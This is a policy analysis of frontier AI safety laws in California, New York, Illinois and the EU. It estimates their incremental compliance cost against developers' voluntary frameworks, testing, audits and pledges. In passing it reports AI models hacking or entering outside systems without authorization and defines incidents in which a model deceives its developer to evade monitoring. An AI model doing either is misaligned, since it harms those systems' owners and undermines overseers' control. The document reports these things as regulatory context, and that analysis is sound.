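# What mandatory safety duties cost frontier AI developers, and what the developers already do voluntarily

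## The duties in law and how to define their cost

Frontier AI safety laws place duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They aim to prevent rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. The European Union's AI Act has imposed comparable duties since August 2025. California enacted the first such law in the United States in September 2025, followed by New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026.

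The cost of these laws is hard to estimate because leading developers were already doing many of the things the laws require. The size of a safety budget is therefore a poor guide to how much a law added to it. An estimate needs an exact account of the duties and a definition of cost that separates the spending a law added from what developers were already spending voluntarily.

### Which models and which companies

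The three state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. An operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25.

By a common approximation, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or just over 10^26, operations. SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, defined a large computing cluster as one capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical speed, a cluster at that minimum would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds (11.6 days) and 10^25 in a little over one day. Real training runs fall well short of theoretical speed,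 so the actual time is more likely to be weeks than days.

Lawmakers use training compute because a developer can calculate it before training starts, and because more compute has generally meant more capable models. No test of dangerousness can give a result that early. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, makes the preference for measures known in advance explicit. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that a definition will apply, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

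Compute is only a proxy for risk. Better training methods can produce the same capability with fewer operations. The California legislature also acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose catastrophic risks.

The revenue threshold identifies the companies that can afford the heavier duties. A large frontier developer trains frontier models and, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Because affiliates' revenue is included, a small laboratory inside a large corporation counts as large. The legislature's stated aim was to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but whether thresholds of this kind achieve that is disputed.

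SB 1047 had no revenue test. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if that computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. A start-up that trained such a model with investors' money would have had to meet every duty in the bill, even if it had no sales.

### What the laws require

The California Legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. SB 53 is its much lighter successor. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill, but amendments brought it close to SB 53. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* shows this clause by clause from the amending bill. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies most of SB 53 and adds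 an audit. The EU's duties are in Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act, and its fines are in Article 101.

| Law | Covers | Testing | Incident deadline | Outside audit | Shutdown | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training compute | Risk assessment before release, with records that let others repeat the tests | 72 hours | Yearly, from 2026 | Capability for full shutdown before training starts | 10% of the model's training compute cost; 30% for repeats | Never: vetoed 29 September 2024 |
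| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; the heavier duties only above $500 million revenue | No set tests; large developers follow their own published framework and summarize results | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | None | None | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operated in New York; exempts academic research at universities | As SB 53 | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | None | None | $1 million; $3 million for repeats | 1 January 2027 |
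| Illinois Act | As SB 53 | As SB 53, with the framework due from 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | Yearly, from 2028 | None | $1 million; $3 million for repeats | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | "Without undue delay" | None in the Act | No standing duty; the Commission can order a withdrawal or recall | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties 2 August 2025; fines 2 August 2026 |

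Unlike the laws that followed, SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would also have required the developer to be able to carry out a full shutdown, defined as stopping the model's training and the operation of every copy and derivative under the developer's control.

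Its penalties rose with the cost of the compute used to train the model. For a model with $1 billion of training compute, a first violation could have cost the developer $100 million and a repeat $300 million, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The developer could also have owed damages.

The enacted state laws largely let developers decide what their safety work consists of. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, secures model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and manages risks from its internal use of models. Gluck points out that neither California nor New York explicitly requires any particular test. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the California law, describes the design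 as trusting companies to devise their own risk management while government bodies check their claims.

Under SB 53 and the Illinois Act, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to comply with its own framework, which matters for cost. Breaking a promise to test whether each model could help someone make bioweapons was once a matter of reputation, but it can now bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

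The incident duties also reach less far than the short deadlines suggest. All three states define a critical safety incident as one of four events:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident
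- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

SB 1047 would have required reports of far more incidents. Its list included any theft of weights, critical failure of controls or unrequested autonomous behavior that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone got hurt. A wider definition produces more reports, so definitions may affect the yearly cost more than whether the deadline is 72 hours or 15 days. The EU Act sets no number of days, but the voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies it sets deadlines of two to 15 days for first reports, depending on the harm.

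The Illinois audit is the main new duty of 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first mandate for independent safety audits of frontier models, though the statutory text is somewhat narrower than that phrase. The auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and disclosure rules and assesses the developer's internal controls, but does not have to test the model again. The auditor gets access to unredacted material, may have no financial interest in the developer, and needs staff or contractors with technical expertise in frontier model safety, who will probably be expensive.

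Smaller frontier developers, those above the compute line but with $500 million or less in revenue, have far fewer duties. In California they must publish a basic report with each new model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents, make no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblower rights. The main civil penalty clauses in California and Illinois name only large frontier developers.

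For a company operating nationwide, the three state laws work almost as a single law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard, and lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. A developer writes one framework for all three states and builds its incident process around the 72-hour deadline. The separate duties are mostly filings. Incident reports go to a different agency in each state, and New York and Illinois each require developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the agency's running costs.

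### Where federal legislation stands

Congress has not enacted a frontier AI law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broad draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July its frontier provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main duties as model cards (published descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments, all scaled to the size of the developer. According to a statement on Capitol Releases, the largest developers would report incidents to a new under secretary in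 the Commerce Department, and the sponsors narrowed the override of state law after seven weeks of comments.

None of this has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from the same month that goes further than the House bill. The draft would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Democrats will hold both chambers from January 2027, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects this could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state rules.

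A federal law would not necessarily add its full cost to the cost of complying with state laws. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states let a developer meet certain state duties by complying with equivalent federal ones, once a state agency has approved the federal rule. California and New York allow this only for incident reporting, while Illinois also allows it for frameworks and audits. But the Senate draft's power to block releases would create a kind of cost that the enacted state laws mostly avoid.

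### Gross cost and incremental cost

The gross cost of a duty is everything a company spends on the activity the law requires. The incremental cost is the part it would not have spent without the law. Gross cost is useful for judging what it takes to run a frontier laboratory responsibly, but only incremental cost measures the burden of a statute.

The duties in the table produce five kinds of cost, which behave differently as a company grows:

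- Fixed staff and systems. These include writing and reviewing the framework, securing model weights, running an anonymous channel for whistleblowers, paying the yearly auditor and filing disclosure statements. The bill is much the same for one model as for ten.
- Cost per model. Each new or substantially modified frontier model needs a published report and, under most frameworks, a round of testing.
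- Cost per incident. Someone has to detect the event, decide whether it meets the legal definition, investigate and file in time.
- Delay. A finished model that waits for a test or an approval earns nothing while it waits, and competitors may overtake it. No enacted law in the table sets a fixed waiting period, but a duty to finish tests can create one.
- Penalties and liability. These are the fines and damages a company can expect to pay, each weighted by its probability.

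Put together, they give this formula:

*incremental cost = (required spending − spending already made by choice) + delay + expected penalties*

The bracket contains the first three kinds of cost. The subtraction must be done separately for each duty, and no result can go below zero. A company that spends $5 million more on testing than any law demands cannot use the surplus to offset the cost of an audit it has never commissioned. Similarly, only delay beyond the time the company would have waited anyway counts. Expected penalties are the chance of a violation times the likely fine. They fall as compliance spending rises, so an estimate that assumes both perfect compliance and frequent fines counts the same burden twice.

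### Three companies and one calculation

Three invented companies illustrate the scale of the fines. Company A has yearly revenue of $68 billion. This is an annualized figure, four times the $17 billion in revenue that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had in the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune reported in November from the company's securities filing. A $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of Company A's revenue. The EU maximum of 3% of revenue would be about $2 billion.

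Company B has $500 million in revenue, exactly the state threshold. If it earned one dollar more, the full set of large-developer duties would apply the following year. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of B's revenue. Three percent of its revenue is $15 million, so the EU's alternative cap of €15 million applies as long as a euro is worth more than a dollar.

Company C has $20 million in revenue. It can cross the compute threshold only with investors' money, since a training run at SB 1047's cost threshold would take five years of its revenue. It is more likely to adapt a model that another company trained. SB 53's threshold is based on the compute a company itself used for training, so light adaptation of another firm's frontier model does not make C a frontier developer. If C trained its own model above the EU's threshold, the €15 million cap would equal most of a year's revenue.

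Suppose that A releases four frontier models a year and already spends $10 million testing each one for dangerous capabilities. (All figures in this example are made up.) A new law requires tests of the same standard, plus a written summary that costs $50,000 per model. A also faces a 2% chance each year of a $1 million fine for a mistake in the paperwork.

| | Gross cost | Already spent by choice | Incremental cost |
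|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, four models | $40,000,000 | $40,000,000 | $0 |
| Written summaries | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Delay | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Expected penalty | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Total | $40,220,000 | $40,000,000 | $220,000 |

The law requires $40.2 million of work but costs A $220,000, about half of one percent of that. A rival with the same release schedule and no testing program would bear the full $40.2 million, plus whatever it lost while first tests delayed its models. Both totals are correct measures of the law's cost, and they differ because A was already doing nearly all of the required work.

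The cost estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the middle column, which is a guess about what would happen without the law. The California legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks, which suggests that the law adds little cost for them. But the companies may have done some of that work to prepare for laws they expected, and counting it as voluntary would understate the law's cost.

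It is just as easy to overstate the law's cost, perhaps by a lot, by attributing a developer's whole security budget to SB 53. Securing model weights protects the developer's most valuable property as well as the public, and a company would pay for much of it whatever the law required.

The duties also make it harder for a developer to change its plans, a cost that doesn't appear in any budget. Before 2026 a developer could cut its tests short when a competitor moved first. A large developer in California that wants to do so now has to amend its framework and publish the change with a justification within 30 days, or risk a penalty. This costs the company nothing in a year when it would have kept its promises anyway, but may cost it a great deal in a close race. The risk of a penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less.

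When several laws are in force, the cost assigned to each also depends on the order in which they are counted. If no other frontier law is assumed, the Illinois framework duty costs a large developer as much as California's does. Once California's SB 53 is counted, the Illinois duty adds almost nothing, and nearly all of the Illinois Act's cost comes from the audit, the filings and the fees. Adding up three estimates that each assume no other law exists would count the cost of the same framework three times.

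## What leading developers did before the law required it

Company A's result in the worked example depended on the $40 million it already spent voluntarily on testing. For real companies, voluntary spending has to be worked out from the record of what they promised and did before the laws took effect.

The eight companies that matter most here are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. All eight exceed the $500 million revenue threshold when their affiliates are included, though it is not public whether each has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. The best baseline date is September 2025, when California enacted SB 53, because anything a company did later may be a response to the law.

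### Two rounds of pledges

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to voluntary safety standards, according to COSSA's *White House Secures Commitments from Leading AI Companies for Safer AI Development*. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders "red-team" new models before release, which means deliberately attacking a model to find out what harm it can do. These tests were to cover risks including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication, according to Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*. The companies also promised to share information about risks, protect the weights of unreleased models, and publish reports on what each new model could and could not do.

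The White House pledge was non-binding and covered only future models more capable than those already available, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, including Nvidia, IBM, Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce, according to Saenz's *White House Secures A.I. Safeguard Agreements From Eight Additional Tech Companies*. Apple joined in 2024, bringing the total to 16 signatories, including every leading developer except xAI.

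The second round of commitments, made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, was more demanding. Sixteen companies from several countries, including xAI, agreed to each publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. Each company would use its framework to define the level of risk it considered intolerable. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Four more companies signed later.

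By December 2025 only twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. At least eight of the 20 signatories therefore still had not published one ten months after the deadline. All eight leading developers had, although xAI had only a draft in February 2025 and published the final version in August, after missing its own May deadline.

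The Seoul pledge is the closest voluntary counterpart to the main duty in SB 53, and every company likely to face that duty had at least a framework document in place when the law passed. Having a framework therefore adds almost no cost for them. The cost of following it is harder to judge and depends on what the document contains.

### What the frameworks contain

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR's survey checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements. The table gives the survey's counts separately for the eight leading developers and the four other companies (Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver).

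| Element | Leading developers (of 8) | Others (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 7 | 2 |
| Security for model weights | 8 | 3 |
| Safeguards on released models | 8 | 4 |
| Conditions for halting release | 7 | 2 |
| Conditions for halting development | 6 | 2 |
| Tests meant to draw out a model's full capabilities | 6 | 1 |
| When and how often to test | 6 | 3 |
| Oversight of the framework | 8 | 4 |
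| A process for updating the framework | 8 | 4 |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all nine elements in their frameworks. Among the other leading developers, Nvidia lacks four, xAI lacks three and Amazon lacks one. A law that required only these nine elements would therefore add very little for the first five companies. Smaller developers' frameworks have fewer of the elements on average, but G42, an Abu Dhabi company, also has all nine, so size alone does not explain the differences.

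An element counts as present even if the wording commits the company to little. OpenAI and xAI both count as having thresholds, for example. OpenAI states in its framework that it does not deploy models above its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, while xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". A regulator could hold OpenAI to its wording far more easily than it could hold xAI to its own, so the same statute can impose different duties on two competitors.

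### Testing by developers, outsiders and governments

Leading developers were testing for dangerous capabilities well before any state required them to describe those tests. Their safety frameworks most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, when Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, it ran uplift studies with novices, checked whether the model could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. OpenAI reported that one of its systems was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

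The companies measure different things. OpenAI's threshold for biological risk compares a novice using the model with a novice using the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's compares having the model's help with having no generative AI. Microsoft grades risk from low to critical, partly by how skilled the person receiving help already is. An uplift study needs a control group, and each definition implies a somewhat different one. No enacted state law fixes a single definition, and one that did could force some companies to repeat costly studies they had already run to another standard.

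Seven of the eight leading developers promised outside red-teaming when they signed the 2023 pledge. But the pledge set no minimum for the number of outside testers, the length of their work or their level of access, so a company could fulfill it with either a week or months of contracted work.

Government testing began later and involved fewer companies. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The US institute and its British counterpart then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the results in November and December 2024. The US institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the British one is now the AI Security Institute.

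No enacted state law requires this kind of test, so the estimate excludes its cost. That could change if Congress acts. Microsoft's policy paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for pre-release government testing of the most advanced models to be "mandatory under the rule of law". Such a rule would cost a company much less if it already gives a government institute early access to its models.

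Companies may cut back voluntary testing when they are in a hurry. In September 2026 The New York Times reported, from company emails, that OpenAI executives had called for faster testing and that the appropriate security checks did not take place (summarized by Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Staff gave warnings months before OpenAI's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A baseline that assumes OpenAI would always have tested to its usual standard would therefore somewhat overstate its voluntary testing and understate what an enforceable duty costs, though one case is not enough to tell by how much.

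### Published reports, security of weights and incidents

Developers usually publish a model card, also called a system card, with each new model. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, before the White House pledge, and the practice has since become normal. In 2025, however, three leading developers departed from it:

- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March as an experimental model and published its model card about three weeks later.
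- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

SB 53 requires the report by the day of release. Google and xAI both eventually wrote one, so writing it was clearly not the obstacle. To comply with the law, they would have had to write it faster or hold the release for several weeks. Holding the release would be far more expensive, and it belongs under delay in the cost formula.

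All eight frameworks cover security for model weights, as did the 2023 pledge. Confirming that the companies deliver the promised protection is much harder, because publishing the details of their defenses would weaken them. An estimate can still treat most spending on weight security as voluntary. Meta's openly released models are an exception, since anyone may download them.

Incident disclosure has the weakest voluntary record. Neither pledge set a deadline for reporting incidents to a government. In 2026, Anthropic reported four cases of Claude models entering other organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI reported test incidents of their own, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. But by then SB 53 was in force, and public attention to such incidents was intense. In October a White House task force told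 developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Disclosures made under that much pressure don't show that the companies would have disclosed the incidents anyway.

### Promises to pause

A promise to stop developing or releasing a model is potentially the most expensive commitment in a safety framework, and it has changed the most. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. The other signatories of the Seoul pledge then made a similar promise. In METR's December 2025 count, seven of the eight leading developers had conditions for halting a release and six had conditions for halting development. Meta's framework, for example, commits it to stop development if a model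 reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk.

Most of these promises had loopholes. OpenAI's April 2025 revision lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced its unconditional promise to pause with a statement that it would consider delaying development if it was leading the race and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would not make the world safer while competitors continued. The new policy, version 3.0, also separated the steps Anthropic would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry, and Anthropic promised regular public risk reports.

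On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model." This is some evidence that developers do pause in practice. But the halt came after a summer of serious incidents, so we can infer little from it about what the company would do in a calmer year with a competitor close behind.

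### How outside raters score the record

The most detailed study of the frameworks comes from SaferAI, a French nonprofit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve against 65 weighted criteria. It takes the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and groups them into risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance.

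Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best performer on every criterion. This was 54%, three times the median. The gap between ceiling and median was widest in governance (75% and 20%) and narrowest in risk analysis (39% and 17%). The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while parts of the science needed for risk analysis may not exist yet.

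These scores measure companies against nuclear-style risk management, a much higher standard than SB 53, so they don't show what share of the law's requirements each company already met. SB 53 requires a company to describe its own approach and follow it, even if the approach is mediocre. The study also rated written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. The study lists this gap and the subjectivity of scoring among its limitations.

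The individual findings are more useful for costing than the totals, because they show where a new duty would find little existing work:

- Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds rest on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure.
- Most scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet.
- Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.
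- The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75%.

Based on the third finding, the Illinois audit looks like mostly new spending for most of the twelve companies. An outside audit costs less when a company's own auditors have already documented its controls, and in December 2025 most of the twelve had published no evidence of an internal audit function.

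Stelling and colleagues also found that some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that several companies measured their risk relative to competitors. If every company may relax its safeguards once another has, all of them could lower their standards without breaking their commitments. The same legal duty would then add more to their costs, because less of what it requires would already be in place.

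Two other ratings cover more than the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers received grades in the D range. The grades are based on whether a company's practices are adequate to the danger, so a company can fail while doing everything the law requires.

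*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) comes closer to providing the evidence a cost estimate needs. It scores the 16 signatories of the 2023 pledge on whether their public conduct showed that they had kept it. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On securing model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

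That last result seems to contradict METR's finding that every leading developer's framework covers weight security. One reason is that the study included companies such as Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce, which signed the pledge but are not frontier developers. The other is that the study could credit only what companies had disclosed, and security is the practice they have most reason to keep quiet about. A score of zero on weight security is therefore weak evidence that a company spends nothing on it. Low scores on model reports and red-teaming are stronger evidence that a company does little, because companies benefit from disclosing that work.

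### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, a year after California enacted SB 53, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text in which the six companies made new promises. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft and Amazon, which both have frameworks, did not sign.

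The accord sets out four layers of control, which Mascellino describes in some detail:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
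4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

These commitments had no dates for two months, until the companies agreed to a timetable with the administration's task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the timetable in full. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that date, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The timetable sets no date for finishing an audit.

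There is also no penalty for missing a deadline. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The text leaves room for a later law: "it may make sense to codify these steps". Faisal (2026) adds in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has yet defined the "critical areas" that the controls are meant to cover.

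Reactions differed mainly on whether self-regulation is enough. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path to a self-regulatory standard but says it leaves other questions of frontier governance open. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, signed it but called it only "a start", as Basu reports. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press he was skeptical of placing "so much faith in self-policing".

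The accord matters to the cost of the laws chiefly because of its third layer. Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028. Even if six of the eight leading developers already have an external auditor by then, it would probably be wrong to treat the Illinois audit as existing practice with almost no incremental cost. First, the companies signed the accord after Illinois had enacted its law, when they knew they would need an auditor within about 15 months. Second, the accord's auditor assesses whether the safety controls work, while the Illinois audit mainly checks compliance. Using one firm for both would save some of the cost, but that firm would still have to do the compliance audit.

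A sensible estimate of the audit's cost would therefore be a range. The upper end is the full price, assuming no leading developer would have commissioned an audit without the law. The lower end is the price of adding a compliance review to an audit already under way. Only the upper end applies to Microsoft and Amazon, unless they have their own arrangements.

The rest of the accord changes the baseline less. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of its steps in some form or had previously committed to them.

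### Does the law codify existing practice or take away a freedom?

Supporters of SB 53 argued that it required little that was new. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, states this more directly than the legislature's own findings: "SB 53 codifies these voluntary commitments". It names Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had made them. If so, the law adds little beyond some paperwork for the leading developers.

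The same press release also argues that the law would create "a level playing field". A company that tests thoroughly by choice risks losing business to one that does not. If the law binds both, the careful company may come out ahead, and the law's incremental cost to it could be negative. This seems right in principle but is less persuasive for SB 53, which lets the less careful company promise less.

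The opposing argument is that mandatory duties take away companies' freedom to change their plans. A company may learn that a voluntary test is useless, find a cheaper one, or decide that a competitor's release justifies a different approach. Stelling and colleagues accept that vague wording may be a pragmatic response to technical uncertainty, even though it makes companies harder to hold to account.

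We can roughly estimate the cost of losing that freedom with invented numbers. Suppose Company A has a one in ten chance each year of facing a race in which releasing a model before finishing its tests would bring in $50 million. Breaking its public promise would cost it $20 million in lost trust, so it would gain $30 million by releasing early. A law that prevented the early release would cost A an average of $3 million a year (10% of $30 million), which is more than ten times the $220,000 that the law cost A in the earlier example.

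Losing the same freedom costs much less under SB 53. A could release the model and pay a fine of up to $1 million, which puts the expected cost at $100,000 a year for a single violation, or it could avoid the fine by first amending its framework and publishing its reasons. The true cost is probably somewhat higher, because customers and investors may punish a company more for breaking the law than for breaking a promise, and because one release could involve several violations. Still, the objection is much weaker against SB 53, which lets companies rewrite their own commitments, than against SB 1047 or the Senate draft that would let the government block a release.

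The history of the frameworks supports part of the objection. Companies did use their freedom to revise them. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its unconditional promise to pause, which fits the worry that companies promise less when their promises are enforceable. But Anthropic gave competition as its reason, and OpenAI had loosened its own framework five months before SB 53 became law. Companies began weakening their promises before they could be fined for breaking them, so the law is at most part of the cause.

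The view that the laws codify existing practice is mostly right for the enacted state laws and the five companies with complete frameworks. It is wrong about outside audits and incident-reporting deadlines, which few or no developers had adopted voluntarily. It is weaker for Nvidia and xAI, whose frameworks had gaps.

### The baseline for later estimates

The table marks a practice as universal if all eight leading developers had adopted or promised it by the end of 2025, common if five to seven had, and rare if four or fewer had. Where the evidence is a promise, the label shows how many developers made it, and they may have spent less than the promise implied.

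The incremental cost for the whole group is the gross cost per company multiplied by the number of companies that don't already do the work. If a duty costs $10 million per company and six of the eight already do the work, the incremental cost is $20 million. The other two companies pay all of it, so the average of $2.5 million doesn't match what any company pays.

| Practice | Baseline | Evidence | Treatment in an estimate |
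|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Universal | All eight had one by August 2025 | Count only legal review and amendments |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Common | Six of eight frameworks set out when to test | Little new cost for the six; up to the full cost for Nvidia and xAI |
| Outside red-teaming | Common | Seven of eight pledged it in 2023, with no minimum standard | Count the difference if a law sets a minimum |
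| Testing by government institutes | Rare | OpenAI and Anthropic signed US agreements in 2024 | Leave out, since no enacted state law requires it |
| Published model reports | Common | Normal practice, but three companies published late or not at all in 2025 | Little cost for writing; count possible delay |
| Security of model weights | Universal | In all eight frameworks, but outsiders cannot verify it | Treat most spending as voluntary |
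| Incident reports to a government by a deadline | Rare | Neither pledge set a deadline; the 2026 disclosures came after SB 53 took effect | Count nearly the full cost |
| Conditions for halting a release | Common | Seven of eight frameworks, often with loopholes | Subtract only the delay a company would have accepted anyway |
| Conditions for halting development | Common | Six of eight frameworks; Anthropic weakened its promise in 2026 | As above, with more doubt |
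| Outside audit of safety controls | Rare | Six companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 | Use a range, from an added compliance review to the full price |

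## The cost of testing before release

The earlier example used an invented figure of $10 million per model for Company A's testing. Published prices allow a better estimate, but they cover some stages of testing better than others. Researchers often publish what it costs to run a model through a set of tasks. Developers rarely publish what they pay the specialists who design the tests, attack the model and interpret the results, which is probably most of the cost.

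### Why stronger models cost more to test

Developers usually start with cheap tests and move on to expensive ones only if the cheap ones leave doubt. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from an industry body, divides the work into three kinds of assessment:

- A relative capability assessment compares the new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer has already judged safe. If the new model is clearly weaker, testing can stop there.
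- A bottleneck assessment looks for particular skills that experts think stand between an amateur and serious harm, such as laboratory technique.
- A threat simulation takes people, with and without the model, through a long stretch of a dangerous task or a harmless stand-in for it.

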